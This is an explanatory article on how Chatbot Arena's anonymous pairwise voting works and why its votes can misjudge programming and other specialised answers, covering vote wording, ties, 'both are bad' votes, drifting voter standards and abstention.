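# Chatbot Arena's pairwise voting protocol and its limits for programming and other specialised tasks

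## Chatbot Arena and how one comparison runs

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its users' votes. A visitor types in a request, the site shows answers from two models without naming them, and the visitor says which answer is better. Arena uses many such votes to calculate a rating for each model and publishes the ratings as a leaderboard. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It now also ranks models that make images and videos, search the web or build websites.

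Chatbot Arena calls each comparison a battle. The person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, and nobody checks the verdict against a correct answer. This makes the method easy to apply to almost any subject, but it is unclear how reliable votes are on tasks that take expertise or testing to judge. In programming, for example, code can read well and still fail when run.

### From student project to company

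Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023. It covered nine models and was based on about 4,700 votes that users had cast since 24 April. Vicuna, a model the organisers had built themselves, came first. The organisers belonged to LMSYS, a research collective. LMSYS (2024) describes the site as a joint project of its members and SkyLab, a computing laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

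The audience grew quickly. By January 2024 the site had collected around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, according to the founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which added that leading developers already cited the leaderboard widely. That September the project moved to its own web address. *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) explained the move partly by a wish for more independence. In April 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and used the name LMArena. The site then had one million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The project took its present name, Arena, in January 2026.

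Anastasios Angelopoulos, a co-founder and the chief executive, reported the newest figures in June 2026 in *$100M in eight months*: more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes, 10 million monthly visitors and revenue running at $100 million a year. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

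Most voters pay nothing. The company's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. Constantin (2026) explained in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Some of the firms on the leaderboard are therefore also the kind of customer the company depends on for revenue. LMArena wrote in June 2025 that it treated all models the same in evaluation and that the votes alone decided the outcome.

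Developers can also get feedback from Arena's voters before releasing a model by submitting unreleased versions, which appear in battles under codenames. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) reported more than 300 such tests by April 2025. A developer may test several variants and then choose which to release, but only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard. LMArena presents this testing as a benefit because companies learn which phrasing people find helpful or which code they prefer. However, a high rating can then partly reflect how much feedback from Arena's voters a developer has had and used.

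### One battle, from the prompt to the names

Suppose a user wants a Python function that reads the dates in a text file. The user opens Arena in Battle Mode and describes the task in a text box. Arena supplies no set question, so the prompt can be as precise or vague as the user makes it. This user does not mention that the file contains dates in more than one format.

Arena then draws two models at random, but some models and pairs are more likely to be drawn than others. In the first week, Zheng and colleagues matched models they expected to be close in strength, then switched to equal chances for all pairs to get better coverage. Chiang and colleagues later favoured the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. By mid-2025, LMArena was also favouring new models, to collect data on them quickly, and top-rated ones, because visitors wanted to try the best systems.

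Both models receive the same prompt, and their answers appear side by side without the models' names. Answer A is a short function that works. Answer B is longer and well laid out, with a heading, a comment on each step and an example call, but its function gets one date format wrong, reading 05/11/2026 as 11 May when the user means 5 November.

A user who cannot decide yet can continue the chat. Follow-up prompts, such as a request to skip empty lines, go to the same two models, and the pair stays in place until the user votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026. Early users seldom sent a follow-up. Conversations in the data of Chiang and colleagues averaged 1.3 turns, a turn being one prompt with its answers. Since every conversation has at least one turn, roughly two thirds or more of them ended after the first pair of answers. Flaws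 that appear only in a second or third exchange, when the user has tried the code and come back with an error, were therefore unlikely to affect those votes.

The user then presses one of four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". The user can also leave without voting. It can be unclear what someone meant by choosing a tie or "both are bad", or by leaving without a vote.

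After the vote, Arena reveals the names of the two models. The user may continue in the same chat, but the next prompt goes to a newly drawn pair, and Arena's *FAQ* warns that the earlier conversation may not carry over. The new draw also helps by preventing a voter who has just learned the names from continuing to judge the same two models as if they were still anonymous.

From each battle, the ranking uses only the identities of the two models and the button the user pressed. A user who ran both functions on the file and chose A has cast one vote, as has a user who glanced at the two answers and chose B for its comments.

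Not all activity on the site feeds the ranking. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, which Arena calls Side by Side, or talk to a single model in Direct Mode. The Arena rules for the three modes are these:

| Mode | Who chooses the models | Names visible before the vote | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | Arena, at random | No | Votes count |
| Side by Side | The user | Yes | Votes do not count |
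| Direct | The user | Yes | There is no vote |

Arena keeps the prompts from all three modes for research. The gap between 700 million conversations and 82 million votes does not measure how often people leave a battle without voting, partly because the conversations include direct chats. In 2026 Arena added a fourth option, Agent Mode, for longer tasks in which a model uses tools and works through several steps. Arena scores these tasks differently.

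### Why two answers instead of a score

Chiang and colleagues chose to have people compare two answers side by side rather than use the simplest alternative, which is to mark a single answer out of ten. They decided against marks because the site draws on a very large number of people, and it is hard to make them all apply the same grading scale. A strict judge might give a seven to an answer that a generous judge would give a nine, but both can still agree on which of two answers is better. Comparing answers is also quicker than marking them, which matters on a site that depends on volunteers.

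Choosing between two answers does not, however, remove differences in what people look for. If one voter cares about correct results and another about clear explanation, they may judge the date functions differently regardless of how strict they are. A vote also doesn't record how much better the voter found the chosen answer. A vote for A counts the same whether the voter slightly preferred it or discovered that B had put half the user's appointments in the wrong month.

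Zheng and colleagues also wanted a ranking system that could handle many models, place a new one after relatively few trials and give a single order for all of them. Nine models make 36 possible pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 400 make nearly 80,000, so collecting enough votes on every pair soon becomes impractical. Rating systems from competitive games avoid this problem by estimating each player's strength from whatever matches have taken place. The team began with Elo, the system used in chess, and later replaced it with a related statistical model.

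### Why hidden names and open prompts

A voter who knows that an answer comes from a famous laboratory, or from a model they pay for, may judge the name as well as the text. Arena's organisers say they hide the names to remove this bias and make the comparison fair. They also had a stake in hiding them, because their own model, Vicuna, was among the first contestants, and a win with the names visible would have persuaded few people.

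A model may reveal its identity by mentioning its own name or its maker's, so Chiang and colleagues searched for such words and removed the conversations that contained them. A keyword filter cannot stop regular users from recognising a model by its usual phrasing or layout, so the anonymity is good but probably not complete.

Chatbot Arena lets users write their own prompts, both to attract voters and to collect varied prompts that are close to real use. Chiang and colleagues offered expensive models free of charge and expected people to come and vote if they could ask what they liked. The conversations in their data covered more than 100 languages, although 77% were in English. In a case like the date function, users also have an advantage over outside graders, because they have the file and know, or can find out, what its dates mean.

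Fresh prompts also make it harder, though not impossible, for developers to prepare a model for the test. LMArena reported that about 70% of each month's prompts are new and concluded in 2025 that no model could predict what it would face. That conclusion is too strong, because nearly a third of the prompts were not new and the company shares some of its data with model developers. Even without knowing next month's prompts, developers can use that data to study what Arena users tend to ask and like.

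### The contrast with fixed tests

Unlike Chatbot Arena, most tests of language models are static benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model and compare the answers with a key. Examples include MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and HumanEval, in which models write short programs and a computer runs each one against prepared test cases. Static benchmarks cost little to run, and anyone can repeat them and get the same result.

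Chiang and colleagues criticised static benchmarks on three grounds. Their questions are not open-ended, so they miss the back-and-forth of ordinary use. They suffer from contamination, meaning that published questions end up in models' training data, so a good score may reflect memory more than skill. And for many complex tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, a definitive right answer is hard to establish or does not exist.

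These complaints concern two separate matters, which the founders use to classify benchmarks: whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and whether answers are judged by correctness or preference. MMLU has fixed questions and correct answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval also have fixed questions, but they use a language model to approximate human preference. Codeforces, a programming contest site, supplies fresh problems every week that have objectively correct solutions. Chatbot Arena has fresh questions and judges answers by preference.

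So the argument against stale questions does not by itself justify voting. Asking people may be the only way to compare the condolence letters, but somebody could test the date functions by writing down what each line of the file should produce and running both answers. If the test cases included a day-first date like 05/11/2026, B would fail every time, however tidy its comments. Without such a date, both functions would pass, and the test would reveal neither the bug nor any difference in readability.

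In a battle, the bug affects the vote only if the voter notices it. The voter may run both functions on the real file and see a November appointment turn up in May, or may just read the two answers and vote for B because it is easier to follow. A vote for B would truthfully reflect the voter's preference at that moment, but it would raise the rating of the model whose function does not work.

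## What voters are asked and which criteria they apply

Chatbot Arena asks voters which response they prefer and lets them choose their own criteria. The rules therefore allow a voter to pick the tidier of two date functions even if it contains a bug. How much a vote reveals about code quality depends on how the voter interpreted the question.

### How Arena words the question

The organisers have never settled on one wording for what voters should choose. In the launch post of May 2023, Zheng and colleagues invited readers to vote for "your favorite answer", then described users as voting for "which one is better", and later for "the model they think is better". These requests differ a little. A favourite can be a matter of taste, while "better" suggests a standard outside the voter. Judging the model also involves more than judging the answer on the screen, since a voter may think the weaker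 answer came from the more capable system.

By early 2024, the site had a short list of rules above the chat. Users could ask two anonymous models anything and "vote for the better one!". Taken literally, "one" refers to a model. Chiang and colleagues, who reproduced the screen in their paper, described users as choosing the better response, and most voters probably understood it that way too. The buttons for the two answers were labelled "A is better" and "B is better". The rules included no criteria for deciding which was better.

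Later wordings put more weight on the individual voter. In *How It Works*, under the heading "Vote for the Best", Arena asks users to decide "which answer best fits your needs" and then choose their preferred response. The sentence about needs also appeared in LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*, at the site's previous address. Arena's help page, updated on 20 November 2026, has a plainer instruction: "Vote on which response you prefer."

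Of these phrases, "fits your needs" gives the user with the date file the clearest reason to choose A, because this user needs November appointments to stay in November. But the phrase appears on an explanatory page, and visitors can vote without opening it.

### "Which would you use?" is an interpretation

None of the Arena pages quoted above uses the phrase "which would you use?", so summing up their wordings that way is an interpretation. LMArena came close to it in June 2025, when it described the leaderboard as based on how people actually use AI. However, a vote records a choice between two answers on a web page, and Arena does not learn from it whether the voter then put the function into a program. Some coding tools come closer to measuring use because they record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion.

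In *UI-Bench*, a separate project from Chatbot Arena, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) compared ten AI tools that build websites from a written description. They recruited 194 people with professional experience in design, web development or related work, showed them pairs of finished sites without the tools' names, and asked: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They considered asking "Which one do you like more?" but rejected it because it might reduce professional standards to personal taste. A designer may like a daring layout but consider it unsuitable for a particular client.

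People asked which result they would deliver won't necessarily test it first. Jung and colleagues required their raters to view each page in full screen, but they set out to measure visual quality and left out loading time, accessibility and code quality, all of which would matter to a designer with a real client. The raters answered only this one question, so the results can't show how much a different wording would have changed the ranking of the tools.

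OpenAI used a similar question as a tiebreaker when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It told raters to apply a set of written criteria first, then settle borderline cases by asking themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Arena voters start with a question of this kind and have no criteria to apply first.

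### Four questions that one vote can answer

A person choosing between the two date functions may be deciding which is correct, which is better made, which they like more or which they would use. These criteria often favour the same answer. One prompt in Chiang and colleagues' data asked for a word-guessing game that draws a snowman. GPT-4 wrote a program, while Llama 2 wrote a plan for one and no code, so GPT-4's answer is better by any of these criteria. The criteria can favour different answers when both look competent, as the two date functions do.

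Anyone who compares the output with the file will judge function A more correct, but someone who saw only the prompt, which doesn't mention the mixed date formats, could fairly call both functions correct.

It is harder to judge which function is better made, because good workmanship covers several qualities that can conflict. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates code preferences that have an objectively verifiable best solution from those that do not. It puts correctness, security and freedom from "code smell" (signs of deeper problems in how a program is built) in the first group, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness in the second. A programmer can time two functions to find the faster, but that does not prove that no faster one exists, and the shortest version is not always the easiest to follow. B's comments and example call help the next person who has to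 change it, while A is shorter and gives that person less to read, so two experienced reviewers could disagree even if neither had missed anything.

Which response a voter likes is even more personal. A beginner may like B because it explains each step, while a programmer who finds such explanations tiresome may prefer A because it leaves them out. Both can tell which they like without running any code.

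Which response is more useful depends on what the user plans to do with it. If the user wants to load the appointments into a calendar tonight, A is the better choice. A programmer who has spotted B's bug might still choose B, correct the one faulty line and keep the comments, because the function will be part of a larger program for years. So a vote for B can come from someone who missed the error or from someone who found it and judged it easy to fix.

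A medical study shows how much results can depend on which quality evaluators are asked to judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 practising physicians to compare pairs of AI answers to questions that doctors had asked at work. The physicians judged five qualities separately, including accuracy and clinical utility. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on accuracy, at −1.5 and −2.1, but on clinical utility Claude scored −13.7 and Gemini +3.5.

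OpenEvidence, whose own tool came first in the study, agreed the data plan with the researchers and sent out the surveys. This is a reason for some caution about its lead, but much less about a comparison between two of its rivals. If the surveys had asked one general question instead of five, the gap between Claude and Gemini would have depended on how much weight each physician gave to accuracy and to usefulness.

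For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course and gave them an hour's training, but deliberately let them decide what "quality" meant. Two raters judged each of 720 pairs of responses and could choose either response or neither. The two raters made the same choice 59% of the time, compared with about 36% if they had chosen independently with the same overall shares for each option. In 19% of cases they preferred opposite responses.

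The same raters also scored each response from one to five. The preference implied by a rater's scores matched that rater's direct choice in only 60% of cases, although most mismatches involved "no preference" on one side and only about 12% were outright reversals. Raters agreed with each other about as much on scores as on comparisons, which weakens one argument for Arena's format, that people agree more easily on which of two answers is better than on a mark. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not run a version with defined criteria, so their figures show how much people differ without a definition but not how much one would help. Their raters were also judging responses to other people's prompts.

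### Why Arena has no rubric

A rubric, a set of written criteria that every rater must apply, would narrow these differences. Chiang and colleagues decided against both a rubric and marks because they could hardly hold so many different people to one standard. Arena names three criteria for Code Arena, where voters try out working web applications, but none for ordinary chat battles.

Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT's raters detailed instructions for judging whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally took priority. Raters could put the more helpful output first only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, describes a 16-page document that OpenAI released after InstructGPT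 as typical of the guidance used to collect such ratings. OpenAI could pay raters to study that document, but someone who came to Arena for a free Python function would probably leave rather than read it.

Arena's range of prompts makes the problem worse. Criteria precise enough to help a voter choose between two date functions would be useless for a letter of condolence, and criteria that cover both would be hardly more specific than "choose the better one". Arena could write a separate rubric for each kind of task, but a person or program would have to sort every prompt correctly before the vote.

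Because Arena gives voters no rubric, it has to assume that they know what they need and can detect the errors that matter to them. It also has to assume that combining their votes gives a meaningful result even when one person votes on accuracy and another on readability.

### The case for leaving criteria to the voter

The best argument for letting voters apply their own criteria is that they judge answers to their own prompts, so they know things a hired rater has to guess, such as how much detail the person asking can follow. In 2025, LMArena added that its voters include subject experts whom labelling firms cannot hire, and that people who vote without pay do so out of real interest. It wrote, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" In its FAQ, Arena says that the best evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion".

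Some researchers who work with experts also distrust rubrics. Feng and colleagues object that a fixed rubric assumes in advance what makes an answer good and applies that assumption to every case. They cite earlier research that found head-to-head comparisons more accurate than rubrics, particularly in fields that need a lot of expertise. Jung and colleagues likewise wanted designers to make one overall judgement without a rigid checklist. But both teams chose professionals as raters and gave them guidance that Arena does not. Feng's physicians knew which of five qualities they were judging, and Jung's designers had a client to imagine. The two studies support comparison without a detailed rubric, but they do not show that voters need no guidance.

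NVIDIA's *Arena*, the documentation for a separate voting tool also called Arena, recommends pairwise voting for subjective tasks that have no ground truth to score against, such as judging which caption reads better. The date function only partly fits that description, because voters may choose between two styles of comment by taste, but the month an appointment falls in has a correct answer.

### The case against

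Voters know why they asked a question but may not be able to check the answer. People often ask for code because they could not write it themselves, which also makes a faulty function hard for them to spot. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that voters sometimes overlook factual errors that experts catch. Voters can make up for missing expertise by running the code, but Arena does not require them to.

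Voters can also misjudge their own needs. The user with the date file may not have noticed that it mixes formats, and so may not know that the program must handle both. A preference formed while reading can also change after a week of using the program, too late to affect the vote. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a related problem, based on asking people which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. The study concerns the choice of task more than the choice between answers, but it is a reason not to treat stated preferences as reliable forecasts.

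Lambert made a broader complaint about data quality. He argued that whoever collects human judgements has to control who gives them and how, whereas Chatbot Arena told its users only to pick the better answer. He concluded that its data could not be as clean as the data companies buy. He also thought that collecting the data perfectly would probably cost too much for a public benchmark, which seems a fair defence of the organisers, though it makes the votes no easier to interpret.

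Chatbot Arena combines its votes into a single overall score for each model. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* criticises existing preference evaluations for relying on one metric, and instead rates 28 models on five dimensions, using conversations with 23,404 participants. A single average is useful to readers whose priorities resemble the voters' overall mix, but it does not show how the people who tested the code voted, which is what a reader who cares only about working code needs to know.

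Optional tags are a middle course between a full rubric and none. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) let users of a voting site for data analysis add a reason to their vote, choosing from tags such as "More accurate", "More complete" and "Better code". Voters can still use their own criteria, and the tags record which ones they say they used. Sun and colleagues found that voters chose "More complete" most often, and that different models led for different reasons. However, voters can skip the tags, and those who use them may misjudge their own reasons. A voter who chose B for its comments might sincerely mark it "More accurate".

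Chatbot Arena could also give voters a short instruction. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) direct annotators to judge what a response contains and disregard how it looks. Under that rule, B would get no credit for its heading. Its comments are a less clear case because they are arguably part of a program's content.

### How a large difference becomes a near tie

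Some invented numbers show what averaging can hide. Suppose that many voters compare the two date functions and that each votes for either A or B. Seventy per cent only read the answers, and because B looks more thorough, 35% of these readers choose A. The other 30% run both functions on the file, and 90% of them choose A. A's win rate, its share of all the votes, is then

0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.245 + 0.270 = 0.515, or 51.5%.

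Arena's ratings use a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, so a 51.5% win rate gives a lead of about 10 points. If every battle between the two models went like this one, they would have almost equal ratings even though only one writes working code.

With the same two functions and the same habits in each group, the result changes a great deal with the share of voters who run the code:

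| Voters who run the code | A's win rate | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | −108 |
| 25% | 48.75% | −9 |
| 30% | 51.5% | +10 |
| 50% | 62.5% | +89 |
| All | 90% | +382 |

A falls behind when fewer than about 27% of voters test. The rating gap therefore depends on voters' habits as well as on the models. More votes from the same audience would make the 51.5% figure more precise but would not remove this dependence.

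Two models that both write correct code could also finish at 51.5% if voters slightly preferred the variable names in one of them. The win rate alone doesn't show whether the models differ in this harmless way or because one has the bug. That matters to somebody choosing a model, because choosing the one with the bug would move appointments by six months.

The example also separates the effect of criteria from the effect of testing. If Arena told everyone to ignore presentation, and the readers, who still cannot see the bug, split evenly between A and B, A's win rate would rise to 62%, a lead of about 85 points. Style control, Arena's statistical adjustment for length and formatting, might achieve part of this increase without any instruction. In the table, persuading half of the voters to run the code has about the same effect, with no change in anyone's criteria. Either change alone would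 leave A nearly 300 points short of its lead among the voters who test.

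## Tie, "both are bad" and not voting

The calculation with the two date functions assumed that every voter chose A or B. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed Chatbot Arena's public log of battles and found that only 64.3% of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were for one of the two answers. Another 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The log contains only votes, so it can't show how many people read the answers and left without voting.

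### What each button records

Voters compare the two answers with each other when they pick a winner or a tie, but judge them against their own standard when they pick "both are bad". Suppose both date functions crash, but A's error is easy to fix. The voter could truthfully press "A is better" or "both are bad", but neither vote would record both that the functions failed and that A came closer.

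The organisers added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, a few days after voting began. Chiang and colleagues later described it, along with the tie button, as an option for users "who are unsure". "Unsure" fits some ties, but a user who has seen both functions crash is sure that neither works. In 2025 LMArena described the option better, telling users that they might find neither response "up to your standards".

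Ties are harder to interpret. The user with the date file might vote for a tie because both functions seem to work, because A's accuracy and B's comments seem equally valuable, or because they can't read Python and can't tell which is better. The voter is unsure only in the last case, but Chatbot Arena records all three as the same vote.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that a tie is a sign of two models being about equally good. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the prompts of 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the models' ratings mattered much less. In a larger set of 106,000 battles, draws were about equally common at most rating gaps, and only 4% to 11% rarer in the 10% of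 battles with the widest gaps.

If a user asks for a simple program, such as a function that adds two numbers, a weak model and a strong one will both get it right, so a tie is better evidence that the request was easy than that the models are equally good. Tang and colleagues also tested rating systems that ignore draws. Ignoring them improved predictions of later results, draws included, by between 0.5% and 3% in relative terms, depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not produce this gain.

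However, draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes in their data. Ordinary ties make up less than 19% of the public log, so their draws seem to include "both are bad" votes too. That would group two correct answers to an easy request with two failures on a hard one. If harder prompts get fewer ties but more "both are bad" votes, the two trends would partly offset each other, which may be why only the easiest prompts stood out.

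### A threshold for rejecting both answers

Chen and colleagues use a simple model to explain when a voter presses "both are bad". Let a and b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the voter's threshold, the lowest quality they will accept. The voter rejects both answers if

max(a, b) < r,

that is, if even the better answer falls below the threshold. In a decisive vote, the voter picks the answer with the higher perceived quality. The model has no rule for ties, though it would be easy to add one by assuming that voters press "tie" when a and b are very close.

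In an invented example using the date functions, a voter who only reads the code gives A a 6 and B a 7, because B looks more thorough. A voter who runs the code gives A a 6 and B a 3. With a threshold of 5, the first voter chooses B and the second chooses A. If the threshold rises to 6.5 for both, the first voter still chooses B, which is faulty. The second finds A correct but too sparse and rejects both, so the working function loses its only vote.

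The share of "both are bad" votes on the same two models can therefore rise in three ways. Voters may raise their thresholds. They may look more closely and find more faults, which lowers a and b. Or the answers themselves may get worse, for instance because people send harder prompts. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either of the first two cases. The difference between those two matters for code, because closer scrutiny could mean that more people are running the programs, while a higher threshold could mean only that voters have got used to better ones.

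### Rising standards for unchanged models

Chen and colleagues wanted to find out whether users' frequent complaints that a chatbot has got worse might reflect a change in the users rather than the chatbot. They kept only battles between models with fixed versions, which were either dated releases, such as gpt-4-0314, or models with publicly downloadable weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. They compared earlier and later votes on the same pair so that new models could not affect the result.

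The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or 1.91 points a month in 2024 alone. Almost all of the increase was matched by a fall in votes that picked a winner, whose share dropped by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties barely changed. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% across all fourteen.

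Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved a great deal. The average model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

The comparison between models was more stable. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of the decisive votes, and that share showed no trend, with an estimated change of 0.00 points a month. The 95% confidence interval for the total change over that year's 7.4 months of data is −1.9 to +1.9 points. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes, and later settled 4 to 6 points below its starting level.

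Chen and colleagues define the stronger model by its rating, which they calculate from votes in the same log. A stable share therefore means that voters in August agreed with the overall ranking about as often as voters in January had, not that they were equally good at spotting working code. If most voters had preferred B's tidy layout all along, B's model would count as the stronger one.

#### The same voters became harsher

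A change in the audience could have produced the rise if, say, enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. Within the same identifier, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. In 3,437 cases, an identifier had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, and there the rise was 2.30 points a month, though with a much larger margin of error.

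Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. Among people casting their first recorded vote, the share of rejections for the same pair rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. These voters had no earlier votes on record, so they probably brought their higher standards from other chatbots. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which is consistent with standards rising slowly over many encounters.

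The identifiers come from network addresses, but a whole office can share one address, and one person can vote from several. The results for "the same voter" are therefore results for the same device or network, and some of the apparent change could come from different people using it.

#### Could the prompts or the website explain it?

Harder prompts, the most obvious alternative explanation, appear to explain only part of the monthly rise. Adjusting for the prompt's language, code and mathematics, and seven tags such as complexity and technical accuracy lowered the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points. On easy English prompts without a follow-up, it was still 1.30 points.

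The easy prompts are a more convincing test than adjusting for the prompt and conversation measures. The full set of measures explains only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so the adjustment could leave a lot out. For example, a request for a date function and a request for a parser that handles twelve calendar systems might carry much the same tags. The best check would be to compare votes on identical prompts, but the log contains no text from the prompts or answers. Chen and colleagues did look at prompts that the log flags as recurring often. Their estimate was similar, at 1.61 points a month, but too imprecise to rule out zero.

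A fixed model can still behave differently if the developer changes its hidden instructions or limits the length of its answers. The rise was smaller (1.16 points a month) among pairs in which both models' answers had stayed about the same length, and larger (2.12 points) among pairs of downloadable models. Because it appeared in both groups, such changes are unlikely to explain all of it.

Programmers changed the code of the website's battle page 56 times during the period. Chen and colleagues measured the trend only within the stretches between changes, so that a jump caused by a new layout would not count. The rise was 1.03 points a month when they split the period at all 56 changes, and 2.61 when they split it only at the eleven largest. They had to date each change by when programmers saved it, which may differ from when visitors saw it.

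Together these tests are strong evidence that something changed in the voters, but the size of the change is less certain. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair with only about two months of data. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Chen and colleagues convert the main estimate into an annual rate of about 21 points, which treats many short trends as one long one.

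The cause is also uncertain. The average quality of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that increased over the same months. A vote also can't show whether the person had higher standards or had checked the answer more carefully. The log ends in August 2024, and standards may have changed at a different pace since then.

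A "both are bad" vote from 2023 means something slightly different from one cast in 2024. Arena could correct for this by keeping some old, unchanged models in battles. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They add that a site should not remove all of the drift, because users' needs may have grown. Someone who wants to know whether a model is good enough today needs to judge it by today's standard.

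### Leaving without a vote

A user who can't decide, or has lost interest, can close the page. LMArena told users in 2025 that there is "no pressure to vote" if they are unsure. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described four voting buttons and no skip button. Arena's current instructions for Battle Mode, updated in November 2026, explain how to vote but don't mention a skip button, and neither does its FAQ. Such a button may still exist.

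In early 2026 Arena began experimenting with battles in direct chats. According to its help article *Battles in Direct*, people talking to a single model may occasionally get a battle instead, and they return to their chat after voting. The article mentions no way to decline, so a person who just wants to get back to the conversation has a reason to press any button.

Leaving without voting seems to be very common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) reports more than three million votes and "tens of millions" of battle pairings. If that means at least 20 million, there was roughly one vote for every six or seven pairings, and perhaps far fewer. The estimate is rough because LMArena does not explain whether a chat with several prompts counts as one pairing or more.

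#### When leaving helps and when it distorts

The effect on the ranking depends on who leaves. In the earlier example, 35% of the 70 readers in every 100 voters chose A, as did 90% of the 30 testers, which gave A 51.5% of the votes. Now suppose that half of the readers realise they can't tell which function is correct and leave. Of every 100 people, 35 readers and 30 testers still vote, and A's win rate becomes

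(0.35 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.90) / 0.65 = 0.3925 / 0.65 = 0.604, or 60.4%.

In this case, having fewer votes improves the ranking and increases A's lead from about 10 rating points to 73, although neither function has changed.

Testers may also be the ones to leave. They copy the functions into another program, run them, find that A works and get on with their evening. A reader who prefers B can press the button at once. The table shows what happens in each case:

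| Who leaves | Votes per 100 people | A's win rate | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 51.5% | +10 |
| Half of everyone, at random | 50 | 51.5% | +10 |
| Half of the readers | 65 | 60.4% | +73 |
| Half of the testers | 85 | 44.7% | −37 |
| All of the readers | 30 | 90% | +382 |

A loses its lead if testers are more than one eighth less likely than readers to vote. A difference that small could easily exist on a site where most pairings end without a vote, and Arena's public figures would not show it.

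Unlike leaving without voting, pressing "tie" affects the score. If the 35 unsure readers all pressed "tie" and each tie counted as half a win for each model, the gap between the models would narrow, with A scoring 56.75%, a lead of about 47 points. Because those readers leave instead, the result depends only on the people who could tell the difference.

The rise in "both are bad" might also be partly due to satisfied users increasingly leaving without voting. Complaints would then make up a larger share of the remaining votes even if nobody's standards had changed. But ties should also have fallen along with decisive votes, by about 0.4 points a month. Chen and colleagues estimate that ties fell by 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.22. This counts against the explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

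#### Skipping before or after the answers appear

Some other projects do have a skip button. *RAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which a language model looks up documents to correct its own reasoning step by step. Professional annotators compared answers on tasks such as planning how to make an item in Minecraft. They used a separate tool that was also titled "Chatbot Arena" and had the same four voting options, but added a "Skip" button and a list of criteria, including accuracy, completeness and whether a plan could be carried out in the game.

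These annotators saw both answers before deciding whether to skip. That is useful when someone realises that they don't know enough about Minecraft to judge, but it also means that a model's writing can affect whether its answer gets a verdict. If a model produces long plans that few people have the patience to check, annotators will skip many of them. Its win rate will then be based on an unrepresentative sample of its work, made up of the plans that were easiest to judge or that went to the most patient people.

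SEAL Showdown, a ranking run by the data company Scale AI, lets users opt out earlier. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025), registered users chat with a model they have picked, and the site occasionally proposes a comparison. They can decline before either answer appears, an option Scale AI says it offers "to reduce bias". If they accept, they see one answer from their current model and one from an opponent the site selects, with both names hidden. The chat then continues from the answer they preferred.

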